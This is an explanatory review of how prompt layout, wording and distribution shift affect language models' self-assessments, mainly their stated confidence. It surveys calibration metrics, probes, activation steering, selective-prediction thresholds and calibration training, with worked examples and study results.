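# How prompt format, framing and style affect language models' judgements of their own outputs

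## Self-assessment, distribution shift and surface features

A large language model is a program that takes in text, computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of one), picks one, and repeats. Chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. People mostly ask an assistant about the world, but they also ask how sure it is, whether the essay it just wrote is any good, and what it would do if a user tried to bribe it. A *self-assessment* is any judgement a model gives about its own answers, text, behaviour or internal states.

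Researchers have studied several kinds of self-assessment. In *verbalised confidence*, a model states a probability or degree of certainty in words or numbers, such as adding that it is 95% sure after naming Canberra as the capital of Australia. A model can also grade its own output, for example by giving its summary of a news article 8 out of 10. In *self-recognition*, it picks out which of two summaries of the same article it wrote. It can describe or predict its own behaviour, such as whether it would take a certain $50 over a coin flip for $120. It can also report on an internal state, as when experimenters alter the numbers inside the network halfway through a conversation and then ask whether anything seems unusual.

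Some of these self-assessments are easier to check than others. An answer key shows whether 95% confidence was reasonable, at least over many questions. Checking a grade requires outside judges, whose own tastes affect the comparison. Records show who wrote a text. To check a forecast, someone has to run the model in the situation and count what it does. No record exists of an internal state, so experimenters have to measure the state or produce it themselves.

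The practical appeal of self-assessment is clearest for confidence, because people increasingly use a model's answers before anyone has verified them. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) notes that stated confidence comes through the same text interface as the answer. Users can therefore get it even from closed models, whose developers do not expose the probabilities and internal numbers behind the text.

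### What a model learns about itself in training

In *pretraining*, developers adjust a network's parameters until it predicts the next token well across a very large body of text. That text includes a lot of writing about AI, such as news stories, research papers, science fiction and transcripts of other chatbots. A model can therefore write fluently about how AI systems behave before anyone has taught it anything about itself.

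*Post-training* turns the predictor into an assistant. Developers train it on example conversations, then use reinforcement learning, which makes responses more likely if human or automated raters score them well. The model learns skills and also a persona, which includes a name, a tone and standard statements about its own nature and limits. *Fine-tuning* is the general term for training a model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. Experimenters also use it to teach a model a habit and test whether the model can describe that habit.

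In the basic version of instruction fine-tuning, a common form of fine-tuning, a template turns each raw example into an instruction and an expected response, and training raises the probability of that response (Sadrieh, 2026, *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*). With only one template per dataset, the model is trained on each task in a single phrasing, and what it learns may not carry over to other phrasings.

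As a model reads, each of its layers represents each token as a long list of numbers, the *activations*. A *linear probe* is a small classifier that uses these numbers to predict, for example, whether the model's answer is correct. It bases its prediction on a weighted sum, *w*·*h* + *b*, where *h* is the list of activations and *w* and *b* are values fitted on labelled examples. If a probe succeeds on new examples, this shows that the activations contain the information, but the model may not use it when it writes about itself.

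### Distribution shift, twice over

A model's *context*, *x*, is all the input it has when it produces an output, including the system instructions, earlier turns, the question and the layout. Let *P* be the probability distribution over the contexts in which a model learned a judgement, or in which someone checked it, and *Q* the distribution over the contexts in which people rely on it. A *distribution shift* occurs whenever *P* ≠ *Q*. For example, a developer creates a distribution shift by checking a model's confidence on one-line trivia questions and then selling the model to hospitals, where staff paste in tables of test results.

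Methods that make models less sensitive to prompt format can still fail when the data changes. *When Punctuation Matters* (Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2025) compared several of them. One, Batch Calibration, estimates a model's bias towards particular answer options over a batch of questions and corrects for it. This significantly reduced format sensitivity in six of eight open models. But when the researchers skewed the test sets so that one label accounted for 90% of the examples, Batch Calibration's performance fell more than any other method's, because the correction relies on labels being about equally common. Fine-tuning on a mixture of formats raised accuracy when the training and test tasks matched, but when the training data came from elsewhere, accuracy fell below that of the untuned model prompted with two worked examples.

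A self-assessment can be affected by changes in two contexts. The model first answers or acts in a context *x*, producing some behaviour *b*. It is then asked about that behaviour in a second context *q* and produces a report *r*. The way of asking is the *elicitation*, which covers the wording, the answer scale and the place in the conversation. Suppose a user puts a physics problem in a JSON file where the developer had used plain text, and asks for a percentage where the developer had asked for a word such as "likely". Confidence falls from 90 to 70. Perhaps the new layout led to a worse answer and the model lowered its confidence accordingly, as it should. Or perhaps the answer is the same and the percentage scale alone caused the drop.

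Writing *r*(*q*, *b*) for the average figure the model states, the total change splits in two:

*r*(*q*′, *b*′) − *r*(*q*, *b*) = [*r*(*q*′, *b*′) − *r*(*q*′, *b*)] + [*r*(*q*′, *b*) − *r*(*q*, *b*)]

The first bracket is the response to a different answer, and the second is the response to a different question about the same answer. An experiment that changes both the answer and the question cannot separate the two responses. To isolate the second, *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* fixes the answer and rewords only the request for confidence. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) instead varies the prompts, groups those that lead to equivalent answers, and computes the standard deviation of the confidence scores within the group.

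A model's forecasts of its own behaviour are harder to judge, because the behaviour has not happened yet and the prompt cannot include it. In a chat window, a model might correctly predict that it would ask permission before deleting a file. With a terminal and a deadline, it may delete the file without asking. The same self-description would then be false because the behaviour changed.

### Invariance, tracking and self-specificity

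A *surface feature* is a property of a text, such as layout, wording, length or tone, that can change while the meaning stays the same. Seleznyov and colleagues give a typical example, two versions of a multiple-choice prompt that any reader would answer the same way. One uses the labels "Question:" and "Answer:" and marks its options A) and B). The other uses "QUESTION-" and "ANSWER-", puts each option on a new line, and numbers them 1 and 2.

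Wording is harder to classify as a surface feature than punctuation. "How sure are you?" and "How likely is it that you are wrong?" are requests for the same information, but the second raises the possibility of error. Whether a feature counts as surface also depends on the judgement. Length, for example, is irrelevant to correctness but relevant to a grade for concision. Adding "you wrote this" to a prompt is not a surface change if the model has reason to treat the statement as evidence.

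With that caution, three tests apply to every kind of self-assessment. *Invariance* means the report stays the same when only surface features change: *r*(*q*, *b*) = *r*(*q*′, *b*), allowing for the variation that comes from asking the identical question twice. *Tracking* means the report changes in the right direction when the answer, behaviour or state it describes changes. *Self-specificity* means the report contains more information about this model than a general account of AI models would. Someone who has the report should predict the model's behaviour better than someone who knows only how such models usually behave.

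A model that always writes "90% sure" is perfectly invariant to rewording, but it gives right and wrong answers the same figure. If it is right on nine questions in ten, it is even well *calibrated*, meaning that its stated confidence matches the share of its answers that are correct. A user still couldn't use that figure to decide which answers to double-check. Conversely, a model's figures may separate its right answers from its wrong ones under any single wording, but all drop by twenty points when the wording changes.

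*Calibration Is Not Enough* has close counterparts to the first two tests. Its *robustness* means that confidence stays steady when the prompt changes in irrelevant ways. Its *stability* means that confidence is similar for answers with the same meaning, and its *sensitivity* means that confidence differs for answers with different meanings. None of the three corresponds to self-specificity, which a confidence score doesn't need if the user only wants to know whether to trust an answer.

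Consistency alone is a poor guide. *Artificial Societies Benchmark* (2026), which tests models as stand-ins for survey respondents, reports that a system called Scout repeats its answers about 93% of the time but contradicts itself on about 21% of opposing personality items, where agreeing with one statement should mean rejecting the other. On a test of values, people gave consistent answers across paraphrases about 85% of the time, Scout about 90%, and the other eight models 100%. Perfect consistency was a defect here because the models were meant to resemble people.

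### Rival explanations of an accurate report

Suppose a model gives a founding date for a small Welsh chapel and correctly warns that the date is probably wrong. At least four things could have produced the warning.

The first is access to internal states. The network's processing may run differently when it has no stored fact to draw on, and that difference may cause the warning. Such a report would rest on *privileged access*, which is information from the model's internal states that the input alone does not supply. Formal conditions for introspection are mainly attempts to define this case.

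Inference from the input would explain the self-assessment equally well, without any access to the model's internal states. The question names an obscure building, and any reader could guess that a model would struggle with it. The input also includes whatever the model has already written, so if its answer was full of hedges, it can base a later self-assessment on them.

The model may instead rely on general knowledge of AI assistants. Its training text contains many complaints that chatbots invent dates. A warning based on those complaints will often be correct, but it would be just as correct if a different model gave it.

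Finally, the model's self-assessment may reflect its assistant persona. If raters in post-training preferred modest replies, the persona will sound modest about chapels and also about many things the model gets right.

More than one of these explanations can apply at once, and a user who only wants a warning may not care which. But distribution shift affects each kind of judgement differently. A judgement inferred from the input should fail when the input hides the difficulty, as with a familiar-looking question that contains a trap. A judgement that belongs to a persona should change when the system instructions assign another persona. A judgement based on generalities about AI goes out of date as models improve, and is misleading for any unusual model.

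To exploit those differences, experimenters can give the same text to a second model. If it predicts the first model's errors equally well, the result doesn't require privileged access. Experimenters can also change the persona while keeping the task the same, or alter the activations while keeping the text identical and check whether the report changes accordingly. Showing that self-assessments track difficulty rules out little, because a model can also judge difficulty by reading the question carefully.

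### How far format alone moves ordinary answers

A self-assessment is an answer to a prompt, so it inherits whatever sensitivity the model has to prompts in general. The classic measurement comes from Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*. They wrote a small grammar for prompt formats in which a field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator and a slot for text. Two formats count as equivalent if they share structure and descriptors and differ only in capitalisation, separators, spacing or the style of numbering. For formats *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, a dataset *D* and a score *m*, the *spread* is

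max *m*(*p*ᵢ, *D*) − min *m*(*p*ᵢ, *D*),

that is, the accuracy under the best format minus the accuracy under the worst.

Across 53 tasks, with ten randomly drawn formats for each, the median spread was 7.5 percentage points. The largest spread was 76 points, on LLaMA-2-13B, an open model that Meta released in 2023. GPT-3.5, tested on 320 formats, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56. Larger models, more worked examples in the prompt and instruction tuning each left substantial spreads. A format that helped one model often did little for another.

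Whole-document layout also mattered. He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, put identical content into plain text, Markdown, YAML and JSON. On HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, one version of GPT-4 scored 76% with plain text and 22% with JSON, while a newer version ranged only from 83% to 87%. On a set of multiple-choice questions, GPT-3.5 gave identical responses to just 16% when the layout changed from Markdown to JSON. That is less overlap than one would expect from the correct answers alone, since the model was right on about half the questions in one layout and about 60% in the other. The most likely explanation is that the comparison counted the same answer in different words as a different answer.

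Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that this kind of mistake accounts for much of the sensitivity reported in the literature. Many benchmarks score a model by searching its reply for a fixed pattern, or by comparing the probabilities it assigns to the permitted options and ignoring what it would write. A correct reply in an unexpected form then counts as wrong. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with twelve templates each, and had another language model judge whether each reply meant the same as the correct answer. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the standard deviation of Gemma-2's accuracy across templates was 0.28 under the usual scoring and 0.005 with the model judge. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92. Human annotators largely agreed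 with the model judge.

The objection applies to Sclar and colleagues, who scored mainly by comparing option probabilities. It does not refute their result, since Hua and colleagues tested later models and never rescored LLaMA-2. The scoring method that produces the instability also varies. Seleznyov and colleagues found Gemma 2 9B very steady when they compared option probabilities and very unsteady when they matched its written answers exactly, roughly the reverse of what Hua and colleagues saw on ARC-Challenge. In both papers, the same model can appear stable or unstable depending on how it is scored. Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026), in *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, found a scoring error of this type in their own audit of small models. They also found that moving the instruction away from the sentence to be classified lowered the accuracy of five small models by between 6 and 47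 points, though the same change made little difference on reasoning questions.

Human annotators checked fifty questions from each benchmark in Hua and colleagues' study, and all twelve templates produced the same verdict, right or wrong, on only 73% of them. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the figure was 52%. The models always took the most probable token, so random sampling cannot be the cause. Average accuracy barely changed because some answers went from wrong to right while others went from right to wrong. Sadrieh found the same pattern in four models. On average, 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example, and a single template was rarely best or worst throughout. These changes matter more for self-assessment than the benchmark average does, because a statement of confidence is about one answer,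 which may be among those that flipped.

Newer models are less sensitive to format and wording, though unevenly so. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) cites a 2026 benchmark by Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick in which requiring structured output harmed reasoning mainly in open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) and had little or no effect on most closed ones. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) asked four models which of two things in trouble they would attend to first, for example a watercolour left out in the rain or a spaniel in a waterproof coat. Rewording 262 such prompts produced no statistically reliable change in how often the models put the living creature first, though individual choices could still have changed in both directions.

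The most demanding recent measurement is *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a Google benchmark of 544 questions that people find easy. The questions come in families of four, a seed and three variants. Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*, reports that a family counts only if the model answers all four questions correctly on each of four attempts. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. Their scores on the family measure averaged 86% and ranged from 80.5% to 92.4%, with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scoring highest.

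That drop is smaller than random errors would produce. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get all sixteen right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶ ≈ 0.61). The leaders did far better, so their errors must cluster in particular families, leaving most families error-free.

The drop from 97% to 86% also partly reflects factors other than format sensitivity. Some of it would appear even if the model answered the same question four times. According to Faisal, the variants alter wording, objects or layout, and changing the objects in a picture changes the question. Kelly and colleagues also kept only seed questions that at least one model in a calibration panel had got wrong. Rojas (2026), in *Google DeepMind launches Humanity's First Exam to test AI reliability*, counts 316 prompts that include an image, and errors of visual perception made up 73% of all wrong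 answers.

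## Confidence estimates when prompts and answers are reworded

Changing a prompt's layout can turn a model's right answer into a wrong one. The model's confidence should fall when that happens and stay the same when the answer doesn't change. How well models do this depends partly on how researchers obtain the confidence estimate.

### Where a confidence figure comes from

The most direct way to estimate a model's confidence in its answer is to read the probabilities it gave to the answer's tokens. Suppose an answer has three tokens, with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5. Their product, 0.36, is the probability of the whole answer. Long answers get small products whatever their quality, so researchers often take the geometric mean instead, here 0.36^(1/3) ≈ 0.71. For a multiple-choice answer, which is a single letter, they can use that letter's probability, usually divided by the total probability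 of all the permitted letters. These figures measure how probable a particular wording is. If the model splits its probability between "Britain" and "the UK", each gets a low figure even though the total probability for that country may be high.

*P(True)* avoids that problem. The model first proposes an answer. In a second prompt, the researcher gives the model the question and that answer and asks whether the answer is true or false. The researcher then divides the probability of "True" as the next token by the combined probability of "True" and "False".

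*P(IK)*, where IK stands for "I know", estimates confidence from the question alone. Researchers have the model answer many questions and mark its answers. They then train a probe on the activations at the last token of each question to predict whether the model will answer it correctly. SAPLMA is a similar probe that uses the activations at the last token of the answer instead.

Researchers get verbalised confidence by asking the model to write a figure for how confident it is. A program then has to find that figure in the reply, and this step causes problems.

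*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) introduced P(True) and P(IK). The larger models it tested were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions when the questions were in the right format. P(IK) partly generalised to new kinds of task, but it was less well calibrated on them. P(IK) rose, as it should, when the prompt contained a relevant source text or a hint towards solving a maths problem. The models of 2022 were far weaker than today's and had much less post-training, so the paper now matters mainly for its methods, though its caveats about question format and new tasks still hold.

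### Calibration error, Brier score and AUROC

*Expected calibration error* (ECE) sorts answers into bins *B*₁ to *B*ₘ by confidence. In each bin it compares the average confidence with the share of correct answers, and then averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σ (|*B*ₘ| / *n*) × |accuracy(*B*ₘ) − confidence(*B*ₘ)|

The *Brier score* is the average squared distance between each confidence *p*ᵢ and the outcome *c*ᵢ, which is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one:

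Brier = (1/*n*) Σ (*p*ᵢ − *c*ᵢ)²

*AUROC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures how well confidence estimates separate correct answers from wrong ones. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means that every correct answer has a higher confidence than every wrong one.

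Suppose a model gives 100 answers at 0.9 confidence and gets 70 right, then gives 100 answers at 0.6 and gets 60 right. The gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.2 and 0, so ECE is 0.10. The Brier score is 0.245. AUROC is only about 0.55, because the high-confidence answers are only slightly more likely to be right than the others. A model that always writes "90% sure" and is right nine times in ten has a perfect ECE of 0, but its AUROC is 0.5.

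A subtler gap in these measures is that an estimator can score well on them without using the answers, as a simulation in *Calibration Is Not Enough* shows. The simulation has 100,000 questions, each with a difficulty *d* drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and ten answers per question, each correct with probability 1 − *d*. An estimator that uses only the difficulty, giving all ten answers the confidence 1 − *d*, has an ECE of 0.01, a Brier score of 0.17 and an AUROC of 0.83.

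With *p* = 1 − *d*, correct answers have density 2*p* and wrong ones 2(1 − *p*). The AUROC is then the chance that a correct answer comes from an easier question than a wrong one, which is 5/6. The whole score comes from telling easy questions from hard ones, which would help someone decide which questions to double-check but not which of two rival answers to the same question to choose.

### Robustness, stability and sensitivity

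The three measures in *Calibration Is Not Enough* are meant to catch what the usual ones miss. For *robustness*, the researchers put each question to the model under ten prompts and keep the prompts whose answers mean the same as the answer to a default prompt. They take the standard deviation (SD) of the confidences, average it over *N* questions, and subtract from 1:

robustness = 1 − (1/*N*) Σ SD(confidences for equivalent answers across prompts)

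Say a model names Canberra under five prompts, with confidences of 0.9, 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. The mean is 0.8 and the squared deviations add up to 0.06. Dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of about 0.11, so robustness is 1 − 0.11 = 0.89. That looks high for confidences that range from 0.6 to 0.9, because numbers between 0 and 1 can't have a standard deviation above 0.5, so robustness can't fall below 0.5.

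*Stability* holds the prompt fixed and samples ten answers with some randomness. The formula is the same, applied to the largest group of answers with one meaning. *Sensitivity* compares that largest group, *L*, with the smallest one, *S*:

sensitivity = (1/*N*) Σ |Δ(*L*, *S*) − Δ(*L*, *L*)|

Here Δ is the average absolute difference in confidence over all pairs with one answer from each group. If eight of the ten samples are Canberra with confidence 0.9 and two are Sydney with confidence 0.85, sensitivity for this question is 0.05. If the Sydney answers instead have confidence 0.3, sensitivity is 0.6. A model that gave Canberra 0.3 and Sydney 0.9 would also score 0.6, because the formula uses absolute differences. Sensitivity is therefore a weaker condition than tracking, which requires confidence to change in the right direction.

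The researchers tested ten estimation methods on 11 models from the Mistral, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5, OLMo 2 and GPT-4o families. The models whose size is known have between 7 and 123 billion parameters. The researchers used 1,000 test questions from each of four sets of short factual questions: Natural Questions, SciQ, TriviaQA and PopQA. Besides the methods above, they included two further adjustments of token probabilities, two scores computed from attention patterns and hidden activations, and a separate classifier that learns to predict correctness from the answer text. GPT-4o judged which answers were correct and which had the same meaning. The table gives averages over the models for five of the methods, with SciQ first and PopQA second.

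| Method | Robustness | Stability | Sensitivity | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verbalised confidence | 0.99 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 0.98 | 0.03 / 0.07 | 0.15 / 0.61 | 0.64 / 0.66 |
| P(True) | 0.95 / 0.93 | 0.97 / 0.94 | 0.18 / 0.25 | 0.15 / 0.33 | 0.73 / 0.80 |
| Token probability of the answer | 0.94 / 0.95 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.17 / 0.20 | 0.08 / 0.39 | 0.68 / 0.84 |
| P(IK) | 0.98 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.00 / 0.00 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.82 |
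| SAPLMA | 0.89 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.95 | 0.21 / 0.10 | 0.15 / 0.14 | 0.75 / 0.88 |

P(IK) has zero sensitivity to a change of answer by design, because its probe reads only the question. It is a real counterpart of the simulated estimator, yet it had the best average rank over all six measures. SAPLMA, which reads the end of the answer, is much more sensitive. The researchers suggest that methods respond to a change of answer when they use information from the moment of answering, and the difference between these two probes supports that.

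Verbalised confidence fits the pattern less well. The model can see the answer it is judging, but its stated confidence barely depends on that answer, probably because the figures cluster near the top of the scale. If a model states a confidence of about 0.95 after nearly every answer, the figure changes very little between prompts, between paraphrases of one answer, and between rival answers. The near-perfect robustness of verbalised confidence would then be largely a by-product of overconfidence. An ECE of 0.61 on PopQA is consistent with this, since it means that stated confidence and accuracy were 61 points apart on average.

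The older measures do not reliably capture any of this. The rank correlation between sensitivity and AUROC was 0.26, compared with 0.64 between ECE and the Brier score. Larger models did slightly better on the new measures, though the trend varied by method and model family.

The rewording in this study was mild. The instruction changed from "answer the question" to "provide an answer to the question", while the question itself stayed fixed. High robustness here is therefore little evidence of robustness to larger changes in the prompt.

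### An audit with harsher changes

Karmakar and Chatterjee tested larger prompt changes on smaller models, all open and with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They used five benchmarks, with 500 examples from each, and five versions of each prompt. One version put the instruction before the input instead of next to the request for an answer. Another gave three worked examples, a third left out the explicit instruction, and a fourth asked for step-by-step reasoning. Moving the instruction reduced accuracy most for Llama-3.2-3B on AG News, where the model had to pick a news item's topic from four labels. Its accuracy fell by 47 points to 28%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

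After each answer, the model was asked in a follow-up message to state its confidence as a probability between 0 and 1. On MMLU-Pro, a hard exam with ten options per question, the five main models were right 16% to 29% of the time, and their stated confidence was 60 to 78 percentage points higher than their accuracy. Gemma-3-4B was right on 16% of the questions and stated about 94% confidence on average. The models' token probabilities on the same questions were 25 to 60 points lower than their stated confidence, so the stated confidence left out doubt that was present in the output distribution. On the four easier benchmarks, results were mixed, and stated confidence was sometimes better calibrated than token probabilities.

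Karmakar and Chatterjee also repeated the test asking for a percentage. All five models remained overconfident on MMLU-Pro, four of them by nearly the same amount as before. Llama-3.2-3B's overconfidence fell from 60 points to 32, though the second figure comes from a single version of the prompt.

Rewording the task prompt can stop a model from giving a readable confidence figure. On SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are favourable, Mistral-7B gave a readable number in 0.2% of its replies under the plainest task prompt and in 94% to 99% under three others, although the follow-up asking for its confidence was identical. Asking for a percentage raised the 0.2% to 32%. Replies were limited to eight tokens, so a model that began with a sentence may have run out of room. Averaging over prompt versions would have hidden the failure, because it would have shown a moderate rate of readable replies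 and a calibration error computed only from the replies that contained a number.

A scoring error in the study also affects calibration. The scoring program looked for the answer letter only at the start of the reply or of its last line. When the prompt asked for step-by-step reasoning, the letter usually appeared inside a sentence, and measured accuracy on ARC-Challenge (school science questions) fell from 71–90% to 10–20%. Searching the same replies for answer phrases recovered 94% of the lost accuracy. Errors like this make sound confidence look like overconfidence, because correct answers given with high confidence are marked wrong. This error does not affect the MMLU-Pro result, because those averages exclude the step-by-step prompt.

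The second problem was that token confidence can mean either the raw probability of the chosen letter or its share of the probability on all valid letters. Across 125 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, the choice of definition changed ECE by 0.149 on average. The largest difference was for Mistral-7B on SST-2, where ECE was 0.89 under one definition and 0.07 under the other. Part of the difference arose because one rule was used to identify the model's answer and another to judge whether it was correct. With a single rule for both, the average change was 0.114.

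### Why one study calls stated confidence steady and the other fragile

The two studies agree more than they first appear to. A model that always states a confidence of 0.94 is extremely robust by the standard of *Calibration Is Not Enough* and badly overconfident by that of Karmakar and Chatterjee. The 61-point gap that *Calibration Is Not Enough* reports on PopQA is about the same size as the gaps Karmakar and Chatterjee report on MMLU-Pro.

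Much of the remaining difference comes from cases that the robustness measure excludes. It compares confidence only across prompts that lead to equivalent answers, so it omits cases in which rewording changed the answer. Those cases were common in the audit, and they are where users most need the confidence to change. Because the measure is a standard deviation, it also omits cases in which the model gave no confidence estimate.

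The studies also changed the prompts in different ways. Swapping one polite instruction for another keeps the prompt's structure, while moving or removing the instruction changes it. Model size may also contribute to the difference in results, since only one study included models above 8 billion parameters. But size can't fully explain it, because in the audit it poorly predicted how much a model's accuracy varied between prompts. Nobody has separated these explanations by testing the larger models with the audit's harsher changes and applying the robustness formula.

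### The gap between internal signals and stated confidence

If a model's token probabilities reflect uncertainty that its stated confidence does not, the network may contain better information than the stated confidence conveys. Miao and Ungar (2026), in *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, looked for that information in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three open families.

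Each model answered the same questions 50 times. A linear probe then used the activations at the end of a prompt that asked only for an answer to predict how often the model was right. In Qwen2.5-7B, the probe's predictions, made before the model had written anything, had a correlation of 0.80 with actual accuracy. A second probe predicted the figure the model would write when asked only for its confidence.

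Each probe's weights define a direction in the space of activations. The *cosine similarity* of two directions is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are at right angles. For the probe that predicts success and the probe that predicts stated confidence, it stayed below 0.04 at every layer, so their directions are nearly at right angles.

The number is weak evidence on its own that the two signals are separate, because two random directions in a space of several thousand dimensions are almost always close to right angles. Two probes can also have orthogonal weights and still make similar predictions. Miao and Ungar addressed this second problem by finding ten directions for each signal and measuring the angles between the two sets. The average angle was between 76 and 80 degrees, compared with about 79 degrees for random sets of the same size. This supports a separation, but only in the sense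 that the two signals have no more in common than expected by chance.

The relationship between the two signals depended on the prompt. When the prompt asked the model only to rate its confidence, directions computed from high and low values of each signal were weakly aligned, with a similarity of up to 0.26. When it also asked the model to solve the problem, the similarity fell as low as −0.63. Miao and Ungar call this "reasoning contamination" and suggest that the effort of solving a problem registers as confidence. But they took the activations from the end of the prompt, before the model had written any working, so the request alone seems to have reversed the relationship.

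To steer the confidence, they first collected activations under 11 framings that pushed the model towards high or low figures. For each question they subtracted the average activation in the low cases from the average in the high cases, and then averaged these differences to get a vector *v*. Adding a multiple of *v* to the activations *h* during generation,

*h*′ = *h* + *αv*,

moves the written figure. On competition maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B's average stated confidence was 45% without steering, 18% at *α* = −0.75 and 86% at *α* = 0.75. A vector from maths problems also worked on trivia and general knowledge.

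The full method uses one probe and one vector. The accuracy probe estimates the model's chance of answering a question correctly, and a curve fitted in advance gives the value of *α* that should make the model write that estimate. On the maths problems, ECE fell from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points for Llama, from 35.1 to 3.3 for Mistral and from 36.0 to 10.7 for Qwen.

That is a large improvement, but the method needs an answer key to train the probe, access to the activations and a separate run of the model. The unsteered baseline is also not very stable. Llama's average on general-knowledge questions was 48.5% in one of the paper's experiments and 18.7% in another. The model rates its confidence without giving an answer, so the steered figure depends only on the question and, like P(IK), can't be used to tell a good answer from a bad one to the same question. The experiment shows that a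 model's written figure can leave out information that a probe finds, but here that information is about how hard the question is for the model.

### Thresholds that fail when the template changes

People often use confidence to decide whether to accept an answer. In *selective prediction*, a system answers when its uncertainty score *s* is at or below a threshold *τ* and abstains otherwise. The *risk* is the share of wrong answers among those it gives. To keep the risk below 10%, one can use labelled examples to find the largest *τ* for which the upper confidence limit on the risk is still under 10%. This guarantee assumes that future questions resemble the labelled ones, including in how the prompt presents them.

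Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, set a threshold on Qwen3-4B's uncertainty, measured as the negative logarithm of the chosen option's probability, on ARC-Challenge under a default template and then changed the template. With the default, the model answered 87% of the questions with a risk of 0.073. A formal academic phrasing barely changed the risk, to 0.078. A template that asked for step-by-step reasoning raised it to 0.203, twice the allowed level, while the model answered 67% of the questions.

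Salem and colleagues attribute this to more spread-out probabilities under the reasoning template, which raise the uncertainty score even for correct answers. That would explain why the system answered less often, but not why the answers it gave were worse. Under the reasoning template, it answered about 14% of all questions wrongly (0.203 × 0.674), whereas under the default template the model got only 13% wrong when it answered everything. Unless nearly every error fell below the uncertainty threshold, the reasoning template must have made the model's choices worse as well as changing its confidence.

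Setting a new threshold with examples from the reasoning template reduced the risk to 0.067, but the system then answered only 36% of the questions, losing almost half of the answers it had been giving. The researchers estimate that setting the new threshold takes a few hundred labels.

If a system makes no errors on *n* labelled answers, the 95% upper bound on its error rate is 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*). This bound is 11.3% for 25 answers and first falls below 10% at 29, so a system needs at least 29 labelled answers to meet a 10% error limit. When Salem and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B on a new dataset, it answered no questions after 25 labels, 28% after 50, and 70% after 500.

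### Recalibrating without an answer key

Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026), in *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, calibrate a model's confidence without labels. For each calibration question, they draw two independent responses and record whether the answers agree. One such result is a very noisy measure of how consistently the model answers, but the average over many questions with similar confidence scores estimates its consistency at that score. They then use *isotonic regression*, which fits a step function that never decreases, to convert raw scores into calibrated ones. After that, each new question needs only one response.

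Averaged over 36 combinations of model and dataset, ECE was 0.268 for verbalised confidence, even after a search over ten candidate prompts, and 0.197 for token probabilities. Recalibrating the token probabilities lowered their ECE to 0.069 when done by agreement and to 0.051 when done with an answer key. A variant of the agreement method that trains a new score on the model's activations had an ECE of 0.083 and sorted right from wrong answers somewhat better.

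When the calibration questions came from a different language or task, the ranking reversed, and the trained score had a lower average ECE (0.110) than the recalibrated token probabilities (0.134). Recalibrating the token probabilities on one set of maths problems and testing them on another raised their ECE from 0.101 to 0.140, so a correction fitted in one context can make estimates worse in another. Agreement between responses is also a poor guide when a model consistently makes the same mistake. Zollo and colleagues didn't vary the prompt template, but their procedure needs only two unlabelled responses per question, so a developer could rerun it after every change of template.

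### Training for calibration that survives a shift

Another approach is to train the model to state better confidence estimates. In *CALIBER*, Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) start from the idea that a model's confidence before it works on a problem should be the chance that it will solve the problem at all, while its confidence afterwards should be the chance that the particular answer it gave is right.

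Their method asks the model for both the earlier and the later confidence estimate. In training, the model attempts each problem several times. If three of eight attempts succeed, the target for the earlier estimate is 3/8 in all eight attempts, while the target for the later estimate is 1 in the three successful attempts and 0 in the other five. The reward for each estimate is 1 minus the squared distance to its target. Additional rewards for correct answers and the right output format keep the model from learning to give wrong answers with accurately low confidence.

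The researchers trained 7-billion- and 30-billion-parameter models on maths problems with numerical answers. On held-out problems of the same kind, the smaller model's later confidence estimate had an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that asks only once. The researchers also used those held-out problems to choose which training checkpoint to report for every method, so these figures are slightly too favourable. The tests on other subjects don't have this problem. On GPQA (graduate-level science questions), ECE fell from 0.127 to 0.093 for the smaller model and from 0.090 to 0.025 for the larger. On TriviaQA, it fell from 0.121 to 0.082 for the smaller model and from 0.119 to 0.111 for the larger.

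The models answered about 5% of questions correctly on SimpleQA, a much harder set of obscure factual questions. ECE was still 0.296 for the smaller model and 0.399 for the larger. Another method did slightly better on the larger model, with an ECE of 0.374.

Swapping the two training targets made little difference to the smaller model on the original maths problems. On the other three question sets, the swap raised expected calibration error (ECE) for both models, by 0.118 to 0.145 for the larger one. This is good evidence that matching each confidence estimate to the model's knowledge at that moment helps when the subject changes.

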